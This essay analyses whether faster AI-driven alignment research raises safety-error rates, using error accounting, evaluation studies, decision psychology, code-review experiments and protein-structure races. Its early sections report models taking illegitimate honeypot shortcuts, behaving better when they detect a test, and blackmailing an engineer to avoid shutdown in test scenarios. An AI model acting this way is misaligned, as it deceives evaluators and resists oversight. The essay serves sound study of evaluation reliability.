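# Does faster AI-driven research raise or lower the rate of safety errors?

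## What counts as a higher or lower rate of errors

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers write tests for dangerous behaviour, look inside models for signs of it and try training methods meant to prevent it. Companies and governments use the results to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and they do it fast. Whether the added speed raises or lowers the rate of safety errors depends on several quantities that can move in opposite directions, and on what the errors are divided by.

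A safety error is a mistake in research or testing that makes an AI system look safer, or better understood, than it is. A bug that crashes an experiment does not count, because nobody draws a conclusion from a crashed run. A mistake that makes a harmless model look dangerous wastes time, but it does not count either.

### Two examples of a safety error

An evaluation can reveal its purpose to the model being tested. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives an example involving an AI research agent, a system that plans and carries out research on its own. The agent writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as scheming_test.py. A model that can see the file name can work out that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a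 human reviewer might not think to check for it.

Such a leak can change a result substantially. In November 2026, peralice placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line at the top of the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% figure would have made a safety error by underestimating how often the model takes the shortcut, even though the arithmetic was correct.

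Models can often recognise a test without so blunt a hint. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped some choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave almost no estimate of how far this changed behaviour, or in which direction.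 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

A better benchmark score can also be mistaken for a broader change in behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used honeypots in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of those lowered it to about 1%. Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, whose situations did not resemble the training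 examples. A different training set, one twenty-eighth the size, consisted of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Training on it produced the same improvement on the honeypots and better results on the audit. Without a separate measure that they had not trained on, the researchers would have missed this difference and concluded that the first kind of training had nearly solved the problem.

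Both errors arise because researchers can't safely put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as tests, signals from a model's internals, and experiments on weaker models. Judging how much a stand-in reveals is a hard-to-supervise task, which Bowkis and colleagues define as one that has no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

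### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides some of the most detailed public figures. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and takes part in more than 90% of it. Claude ran none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time in August.

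The 26% covers all AI development, most of which is meant to make models stronger. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power went to safety. Within the research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Both figures are low estimates, because Anthropic counted work that served safety and capabilities equally as capability work. Automated alignment research, meaning research by AI agents on making AI systems behave as intended, is therefore a small part of AI-driven research, which is large and growing fast.

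It is harder to estimate how much all this speeds up progress. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

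The volume of work seems to have grown more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Volume itself matters for errors because somebody or something has to check all the work.

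### Errors made, caught and escaped

An output is one finished piece of research work, such as a paper, an experiment report or a code change. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that checking finds before anyone relies on the work. An escaped error is one that passes every check and that people then rely on. These fit together in a short piece of accounting:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − d)

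Here N is the number of outputs, p the average number of errors per output and d the detection rate. The formula holds by definition for any body of work, whether or not the errors are independent. Faster research can change the number of escaped errors only by changing N, p or d, and which of them it changes depends on where the speed comes from.

Haste is speed gained by spending less time or care on each piece of work, as when a researcher skips a control experiment or a reviewer skims. It probably raises p, since authors have less chance to find their own mistakes, and lowers d if the reviewers are hurrying too. The effect on accuracy depends on what the lost time was for. Cutting a week of re-running the analysis may reduce accuracy a good deal, but cutting a week of waiting for a signature doesn't affect it.

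Running agents in parallel produces more outputs without reducing the time spent on each. Thirty thousand agents need be no more careless than one, so the error rate per output (p) can stay the same while the number of outputs (N) grows. But more outputs need more checking. If review capacity, the total time people and machines can spend checking in a given period, stays fixed while outputs grow tenfold, each output gets a tenth of the attention. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under such pressure to catch fewer mistakes. Parallel agents may also be copies of one model, which makes them prone to correlated errors. These tend to occur together because the studies or checkers share an assumption, a method or a model.

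When work speeds up because the worker is more capable, p should fall. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But d can fall too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An agent can therefore make fewer errors while reviewers catch a smaller share of them. More capable agents also get harder assignments, where p starts higher.

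Faster feedback shortens the time to discovery, which is how long an error goes unnoticed after the work is finished. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Each attempt takes one run to score, so mistakes that the checks cover are found quickly. Alignment research rarely has such a check. Its quick results come from proxies, and a proxy can give the same wrong answer however fast it runs, as the honeypots did for Kutasov and colleagues.

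A laboratory that adopts a better model usually gets several of these at once. For example, suppose a group produces 100 outputs with an average of 0.2 errors each, and its checks find 60% of the errors. After it brings in AI agents, output rises tenfold, the number of errors per output halves, and the overstretched reviewers find only 30% of the errors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
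| Errors per output (p) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Errors made | 20 | 100 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 30 |
| Errors escaped | 8 | 70 |
| Escaped per 100 outputs | 8 | 7 |

The rate falls slightly, from 8 to 7 per 100 outputs, while the count rises almost ninefold. The better work slightly more than offsets the weaker checking, because errors per output fall by half while the share that goes undetected grows by a factor of 1.75. If detection had dropped below 20%, the rate would have risen too. To hold the count at 8, the reviewers would have needed to find 92% of the errors in ten times as much material.

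### Per output, per month, per safety decision

Someone deciding whether to trust a single paper cares about errors per output, and by that measure the group improved a little. Everyone who builds on the work is affected by errors per month. If each batch took a month, the number of false results entering circulation monthly rose from 8 to 70.

A decision to release a model rests on an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence about how likely the model is to be safe. When one error can be catastrophic, the most relevant measure is errors per safety decision, and above all the chance that they lead to the wrong decision. A low error rate per output is limited reassurance, because one assessment can draw on many outputs. If an assessment draws on 10 outputs, each with an independent 8% chance of containing an escaped error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92¹⁰,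 or about 57%. If the rate falls to 7% but the assessment draws on 50 outputs, which faster research makes easy, the chance rises to about 97%.

More evidence is normally an advantage, and one bad study among fifty may change nothing, but correlated errors can remove that advantage. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all give evidence that a new model is not scheming and all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper has a 7% chance of being misleading and those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about three in a trillion. If the 7% is instead the chance that the shared theory is false, and every paper is misleading exactly when that theory is false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 7%. The average number of errors per output is the same in both cases.

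Total risk also depends on the frequency of decisions. At a 1% risk of catastrophe per release, four releases carry a combined risk of about 4% and eight releases nearly 8%.

### Why caught errors are a poor guide

Escaped errors go unseen, and the number of caught errors is an unreliable guide to them because it equals N × p × d, which depends on the quality of both the work and the checking. Twelve caught errors could mean 20 errors and checks that find 60% of them, or 120 errors and checks that find 10%. In the example above, caught errors fall from 12 per 100 outputs to 3, which looks like a fourfold improvement, but the rate of escaped errors hardly changes.

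Retractions, in which journals withdraw published papers, share this defect and also lag, because people have had the least time to find problems in the newest papers. Anthropic's figures on its agents have a similar limitation. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or upwards of 21,000. That rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the filter was lenient. Sometimes the number of caught errors falls because the detector has become less effective. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as the risk of training a model on scenarios close to the test, since misalignment could become harder to find without becoming much rarer.

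Measuring d directly is better. In a planted-error test, researchers put known mistakes into a document or code and see how many a checker finds. Dividing the number of real errors caught by this detection rate gives an estimate of how many were made, so 30 errors caught at a rate of 30% implies about 100 made. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted mistakes resemble natural ones. Anthropic tried something similar with real bugs, and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. These bugs were not easy cases, since skilled engineers had missed them, but they had all caused incidents that somebody noticed. The sample therefore excludes bugs that nobody noticed, which safety errors resemble more closely because they make a model look fine.

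## Experiments on people who judge and check under time pressure

Psychologists have used laboratory experiments for decades to measure how haste affects accuracy, mostly with decisions that take about a second. In these experiments the researcher knows the right answer to every question and can therefore count every error. Studies of doctors, and of programmers who check each other's code, extend the evidence to work that takes minutes or hours.

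### The speed-accuracy tradeoff

People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Because people can choose to work faster or more carefully, a fast worker who makes many errors may be as good at the task as a slow worker who makes few.

Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, measured the tradeoff between speed and accuracy with moving dots. Fourteen students watched a screen on which some dots moved together to the left or right while the others jumped about at random, and they pressed a key to report the direction. Before each block of 96 trials, the researchers told them to answer either as quickly or as accurately as possible. Asking for accuracy instead of speed added 120 to 200 milliseconds to the median response time, and 250 to 550 milliseconds at the slow end of the range. It raised accuracy by between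 0 and 6 percentage points, depending on the difficulty.

In a companion experiment, 15 students had the same instruction throughout, to be both quick and accurate, and only the difficulty varied. When 5% of the dots moved together, the students were right 58% of the time and took about 660 milliseconds on average. When 50% moved together, they were right 94% of the time and took about 550 milliseconds. They were both faster and more accurate on the easier task because the evidence was clearer.

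### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model accounts for both results. It treats a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of evidence. A person starts undecided, midway between two limits, one for each answer, that lie a distance a apart. The evidence moves the person towards the correct limit at a rate v on average, but random noise of strength s pushes in both directions. The person answers on reaching either limit, and makes an error when noise leads to the wrong one.

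The rate v reflects the quality of the evidence and how well the person uses it. The distance a reflects the person's caution, or how much evidence they want before answering.

Both the error rate and the time follow from these quantities. To reach a limit, the evidence has to move a/2 from the start. A movement of that size is exp(va/s²) times as likely if the answer at that limit is correct as if the other one is. The odds of being right are therefore exp(va/s²) to 1, which gives:

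probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(va/s²))

The average movement towards the correct answer is a/2 × (1 − 2 × probability of error), since wrong answers count as movement in the opposite direction. Dividing by the speed v gives the average time:

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2s²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is simply another way of writing 1 − 2 × probability of error. With s set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

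| | v | a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| Half the caution | 1 | 2 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Twice the ability | 2 | 4 | 0.03% | 1.00 |
| Both changes | 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

Halving caution and doubling ability both save time, but halving caution makes errors more than six times as common, while doubling ability nearly eliminates them. In the last row, the person uses the whole gain in ability to work faster. The error rate per decision is the same as at the start, but each decision takes a quarter of the time, so someone who works the same hours will make four times as many decisions and four times as many errors.

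Extra time reduces errors by less and less. Raising the limit distance, a, from 4 to 6 takes about one more unit of time and lowers errors from 1.8% to 0.25%. Raising it from 6 to 8 takes another unit and removes only about 0.2 percentage points. If the evidence carries no information, so that v is 0, the person is right half the time however long the decision takes. If the evidence points the wrong way, taking more time makes errors more likely. With v at −1, raising the limit distance from 2 to 4 increases the error rate from 88% to 98%. A reviewer who shares the author's mistaken assumption may be in a similar position, since each further hour of reading can add to their false confidence.

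When Ratcliff and McKoon fitted the model to the experiment with two instructions, they needed to change only a, the distance between the limits, to reproduce the effect of asking for speed or accuracy. The limits were about 40% further apart when the students were trying to be accurate. To reproduce the effect of difficulty, they needed to change only v, the rate of evidence. *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow ("good enough") processing* found the same pattern when people judged spoken sentences. Instructions to be accurate widened the limits, and plausible sentences raised the rate of evidence.

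Slow answers can be wrong more often simply because the questions were harder. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with a mix of easy and hard trials. People get 95% of the easy ones right and take 400 milliseconds, and they get 80% of the hard ones right and take 600. Most errors come from the hard trials, so errors take 560 milliseconds on average and correct answers only 491. An observer who didn't know which trials were hard might conclude that thinking longer causes mistakes. Studies that let people choose their own pace have this problem, and it affects much of the evidence on code review.

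### Doctors under time pressure

Medical diagnosis is closer to research because doctors have to gather evidence as well as weigh it. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions with three possible answers. They first worked unaided with no time limit and got about a third right, which is no better than guessing. They then answered using a search system for medical literature, under one of three levels of time pressure.

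| Time pressure | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% |

The search system improved results by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high time pressure. The participants knew too little to answer unaided, so their accuracy depended on what they had time to find. This is the clearest case in the medical evidence of haste raising the error rate, and its task also depended the most on looking things up.

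Time pressure has had mixed effects on doctors diagnosing from written cases that give them all the facts. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes an experiment with 42 physicians in which researchers made one group feel that it was falling behind schedule. That group answered faster and less accurately than the other. Two other experiments in the review did not have this result. In one, with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors, researchers encouraged some participants to consider each case fully, and gave others less time and asked them to imagine a busy emergency department. The emergency physicians were more accurate than the less experienced doctors, but the faster conditions did not produce the loss of accuracy seen in the first experiment.

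In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians at a Philadelphia university read cases online. How a case was framed affected whether they identified a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions made no detectable difference. The third also made participants believe they were under increasing pressure to finish, because the researchers expected this to make interruptions more harmful. That experiment had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

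One plausible explanation is that an experienced doctor often recognises an illness from the first few facts of a written case. After that, extra minutes bring little new evidence, so losing them does little harm. If the case description is misleading, more time to think about it may not help either. Time matters more when the doctor could use it to order a test, look something up or ask another question.

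Interviews with 21 general practitioners working out of hours, also covered in the review, suggest that doctors give this up under pressure. They described their work as firefighting, in which they dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information and arranged a safety net in case they were wrong. They complained that they seldom got the feedback they needed to learn from their decisions. Their safety net relied on somebody noticing if the patient got worse. It is harder to arrange for somebody to notice an error that makes an AI system look safe.

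### How fast reviewers read code

In a software inspection, programmers read a colleague's code to find defects before it goes into a product. Their pace is easy to measure in lines per hour, so inspections offer some of the best evidence on how rushing affects checking.

The most widely quoted figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the 2,500 reviews, which covered 3.2 million lines. Reviewers who read faster found fewer defects per thousand lines. The article advises reading at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, and limiting sessions to 60 to 90 minutes. It suggests that someone who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code. Conley, a blogger, also quotes the study as finding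 that above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco its reviewing tool, ran the study, and the statistical methods are described in a book rather than in the article. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the reviewers a pace. They may have read simple, clean changes quickly and slowed down for messy ones, and the messy changes would then show more defects per line however well the reviewers read. The study also counted only the defects that reviewers found, so it doesn't measure the share they missed.

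The study also shows how ambiguous defect counts can be. In about 15% of reviews, the code's author had added explanatory notes beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because the reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the code.

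According to the article, reviewers found about 15 defects an hour in most circumstances. If that rate held at any pace, 100 hours of reviewing would catch about 1,500 defects whether the reviewers covered 30,000 lines or 60,000, so they would find half as many per line in the larger amount of code. Conley finds such a steady rate hard to believe because it should depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

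Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who used the Personal Software Process. In this method, developers review their own designs and code and record the time spent and the defects found. Review pace still affected the share of defects removed after the researchers allowed for each developer's ability. Reviewers who covered 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

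This is stronger evidence than the Cisco figures, because a difference in skill between fast and slow readers can't easily explain it. But the developers still chose their own pace, and reviewing your own work differs from reviewing someone else's. The developers also missed up to half of the defects in code even at the recommended pace.

### More reviewers and repeated sessions

A manager who wants better checking can also add reviewers or repeat the review. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested both at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company. The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months, on a compiler that the company was building for its own use. For each piece of code, the researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and the number of sessions (one or two). When there were two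 sessions, they also chose whether the code's author had to repair the defects found in the first before the second began. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, whether they worked in the same session or in separate ones. Four reviewers found no more defects per thousand lines than two, although they used more working hours. That comparison is based on 26 single-session inspections by two reviewers and 13 by four, so a modest benefit from the extra reviewers is still possible.

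The number of reviewers did not affect how long an inspection took. In most arrangements, the median time from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was about ten working days. Two sessions with two reviewers each and repairs in between took 20 days. The researchers stopped after trying this four times, partly because developers complained that it disrupted their schedules. Repairs between sessions did not reliably increase the number of defects found.

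Four reviewers did no better than two, which is puzzling because reviewers rarely found the same defects when they read the code alone. Larger groups dismissed more of the reported problems at their meetings, and the researchers suspected that some of those problems were real. However, only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted before the meetings turned out to be mistakes in how the program worked. Many of the others concerned style or readability.

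Porter and colleagues could not measure the detection rate because they did not know how many defects the code contained. They considered estimating the total from the overlap between reviewers, a method biologists use to count animals. The simplest version multiplies the numbers of defects two reviewers found and divides by the number both found. But reviewers often found no defects in common, which would have meant dividing by zero. Planting known errors, as later researchers did with peer reviewers, avoids this problem.

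The number of defects found varied widely even among inspections with the same arrangement. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), a reanalysis of the data, reports that the size of the code, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, puts the contribution of team size, sessions and repairs at about 2%.

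The correlation between a reviewer's preparation time and the number of defects found was surprisingly weak, at 0.26, so time accounted for about 7% of the variation. Even this may overstate the benefit of spending longer, because writing up each defect takes time. The reviewers also chose how long to spend, so the weak correlation doesn't show that a strict time limit would be harmless.

Better reading methods did help. In experiments with 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, some reviewers followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions. They found more defects of that class than reviewers with a checklist or no method, and just as many of the other kinds. Checklists were no better than no method. In the drift-diffusion model, the procedure seems to have raised v. In a separate experiment, reviewers who read a document alone twice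 found more faults than those who read it once and then held a meeting, so extra time helped when they spent it reading.

### From seconds to months

Ratcliff and McKoon intend their model for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and they warn against applying it to reasoning tasks with several stages. So its formulas cannot predict how many errors a three-month project will contain. The distinction between needing less evidence and getting evidence faster is more likely to apply to such projects, and the medical and inspection studies give it some support.

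A long project contains many judgements, so small differences in care can add up. Suppose a result depends on 20 independent judgements and nobody revisits any of them. The chance of at least one mistake is 30% with the 1.8% error rate from the example, and 92% with the 11.9% rate. Real researchers do revisit their work, and a strange result in the third month can expose a mistake from the first. Deadlines can also reduce this kind of correction, an effect that a one-second task cannot measure.

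The students in the dot experiments also saw an error message immediately after each wrong answer, which let them learn how fast they could answer without making too many mistakes. Researchers may not find out about an error for years, if ever.

However, much of the time in a long project is spent waiting, which experiments on quick decisions leave out. At Lucent, inspections took about 22 person-hours per thousand lines of code, so a typical piece of about 300 lines took six or seven person-hours, shared among several people over ten working days. The team later tried a web-based inspection tool with developers in Illinois and New Jersey. *A Family of Empirical Studies* reports that the tool reduced paperwork and allowed more steps to be done at once, and that it did not appear to reduce the quality of detection. An organisation that speeds up checking this way loses very little, but one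 that halves the six or seven hours of reading probably finds fewer defects.

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the time pressure. The experiments could therefore show what happens when people have less time, but not how much care people choose to give up when a rival may publish first or a manager wants the product released.

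## Scientists racing to publish first: evidence from protein structures

Scientists mostly set their own pace, but much of their credit depends on publishing a result first, so a scientist who fears a rival can skip some checks to publish early. In most fields nobody could measure how this affected the quality of the work, because there is no agreed way to score how well a team carried out a study. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the field's records to estimate how much rivalry lowers research quality.

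### A model of priority races

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists have an idea for the same project, and neither can see what the other is doing. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started, for example by trying to grow a crystal of the protein. More investment makes success more likely. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long, m, to work before publishing. Quality, Q(m), rises with time, but more and more slowly.

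The project's potential, P, is the value of a perfect result. Whoever publishes first receives a share c₁ of the project's value, and the other scientist receives a smaller share c₂. If π is the chance of finishing first and r is the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards, the scientist chooses m to maximise:

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π × c₁ + (1 − π) × c₂]

Working longer raises Q(m), but it delays the reward and lowers π. Suppose that a rival is certainly at work, and that the rival is equally likely to have started at any time within Δ years of the scientist's own start, before or after. If both reason the same way, the best time to stop satisfies:

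Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + (c₁ − c₂) / (Δ × (c₁ + c₂))

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from working slightly longer, which shrinks as the work goes on. The right side is the loss from waiting. For a scientist with no rival, that loss is only r. A rival adds the other term, which is larger when the winner takes more of the credit or when the two start closer together. The scientist then stops sooner and publishes lower-quality work.

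A project's potential does not appear in this condition, because greater potential raises the rewards for care and for speed in the same proportion. Potential causes haste only by attracting rivals. Scientists invest more in starting a promising project, so each of them is more likely to face a competitor. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most promising projects the most and do them the least well.

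### Measuring quality in the Protein Data Bank

Most teams work out a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of the protein, direct X-rays at them and record how the X-rays scatter. Then they build a model of where the atoms are and adjust it until it fits the data. Better crystals give more detailed data, and more time adjusting the model gives a better fit. But the scientists decide when the model is good enough.

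Nearly all journals require authors to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive calculates or checks several quality measures itself, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these into an index. The first, resolution, is the size of the finest detail visible in the data, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At 1.5 or below, individual atoms are distinct, and above 4 their positions are meaningless. The second, R-free, measures how badly the scientists' model of the protein fits the roughly 10% of the data that they set aside while building it. The third is the share of the protein's building blocks that the model bends at implausible angles, which usually indicates a mistake. None of the three measures depends on how important the protein is.

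Hill and Stein started with 128,876 structures and kept 20,434, each the first structure of its protein and the only one in its paper. To estimate potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each paper in its first three years, using only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation in the papers' citation ranks. They measured completion time from the collection of the X-ray data to the deposit of the structure, which leaves out growing the crystals, a step that can be the slowest.

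They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. In ordinary university and company laboratories, the chance that a rival team was finishing the same protein at the same time was about 10% for high-potential structures and 6% for low-potential ones. Teams completed the high-potential structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

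The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to work out. Larger proteins tend to have lower-quality structures, but allowing for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Because size does not capture every kind of difficulty, Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins but had less reason to race.

### Scientists with less reason to race

Structural genomics groups are publicly funded teams that try to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. If important proteins are harder to map in ways that size doesn't capture, these groups should also do worse on them. The extra decline in quality at ordinary laboratories would then reflect competition.

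| High-potential structures compared with low-potential ones | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | About 2.5 months shorter | About 2 months longer |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower |

The two kinds of team produced structures of similar quality for unimportant proteins, but the gap in quality grew with a protein's potential importance. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

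The comparison with structural genomics groups strengthens the case that rivalry lowers quality, but it assumes that any hidden disadvantage of important proteins affects both groups equally. That may be wrong, because other laboratories might publish an important protein from a poor crystal but abandon a minor protein with an equally poor one. This would lower the average quality of important structures even if nobody hurried. Structural genomics groups rarely write papers, so they have less reason to treat important proteins differently. However, this explanation does not readily explain the shorter completion times.

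A more direct test gave a weaker result. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their structures was not detectably lower. Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the threat of a rival and usually don't know whether one exists. They used human proteins as a proxy for this threat, since those proteins attract more races. Structures of human proteins were about 0.2 standard deviations worse, even though the proteins were slightly simpler on average. But human proteins are also more important medically, so scientists may be more willing to publish structures of them from poor crystals, which could also explain the result.

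Hill and Stein therefore ran an experiment that randomly varied the threat of a rival. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those whose imagined project was heading for a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those expecting a middling journal. Respondents told that a rival was almost certainly at work expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17.

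The group with a likely rival also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but its score for planned checks was only 3.4% lower, a small reduction for a project expected to take a third less time. Respondents may have expected to save most of the time by working harder or setting other projects aside, or they may have been reluctant to admit they would cut corners. Rivalry also shortened the expected time in every other field surveyed, from ecology to optics, and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. Respondents reported only what they intended to do, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed the wider survey.

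### The cost of coming second

How much a scientist gains by rushing depends on how the winner and loser share the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined 1,611 races in which the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. Losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish their work, but about 20% less likely to place it in a leading journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years, giving them 44% of the two teams' combined citations.

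Scientists expect losing a race to be much more likely and more damaging than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%. The actual figure was about 3%, or 8% for the projects most like the one in the survey. The biologists also expected a losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner. Some of the gap between the probabilities may come from definitions, because the 3% counts only rivals with nearly identical proteins. The fear also has some basis, since scientists on losing teams received about 20% fewer citations for their other work over the next five years.

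The model suggests how much this pessimism could matter. Suppose that quality is 1 − e^(−m), with m in years, that the discount rate is 10% a year, and that a rival has certainly started within a year of the scientist. Changing only the division of credit gives these results:

| Winner's and loser's shares of the credit | Years of work | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.4 | 91% |
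| 56% and 44%, the actual split of citations | 1.7 | 82% |
| 71% and 29%, the split scientists expect | 1.1 | 66% |
| 100% and 0% | 0.6 | 48% |

The numbers are illustrative, but in this example exaggerated fear of losing the race does more damage than the real penalty. If the same is true in real laboratories, telling scientists the actual odds would be an easy way to reduce haste.

### Early release and later repair

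A rushed structure may be more useful than a careful one published later, because other scientists can use it immediately and someone can improve it afterwards. Whether rushing is worthwhile depends on how much of the original work can be reused in improving it.

Hill and Stein contrast a survey, which others can extend, with a protein structure, which they usually have to redo. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. Had he released half of it a year earlier, anyone could have added the missing species without repeating the rest. In crystallography, suppose a careful team would need a year to reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms, and a hurried team stops after six months at 3.0. Anyone who wants the better structure usually has to grow new crystals and spend the full year, so the two teams together spend 18 months on a structure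 that the careful team could have produced alone in 12.

Later teams repaired most of the damage. Hill and Stein estimated how good the ordinary laboratories' structures would have been if those laboratories had behaved like structural genomics groups. The best later structure of each protein closed about 75% of the gap between the original and that estimate. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1, while rushing had brought the original out only a few months sooner.

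Whether researchers gain from that exchange depends on what they need the structure for. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein generally requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed the resolution threshold, and about 45% missed the R-free threshold. A drug designer may therefore have waited years for a usable structure that a more patient team could have delivered a few months after the rushed one.

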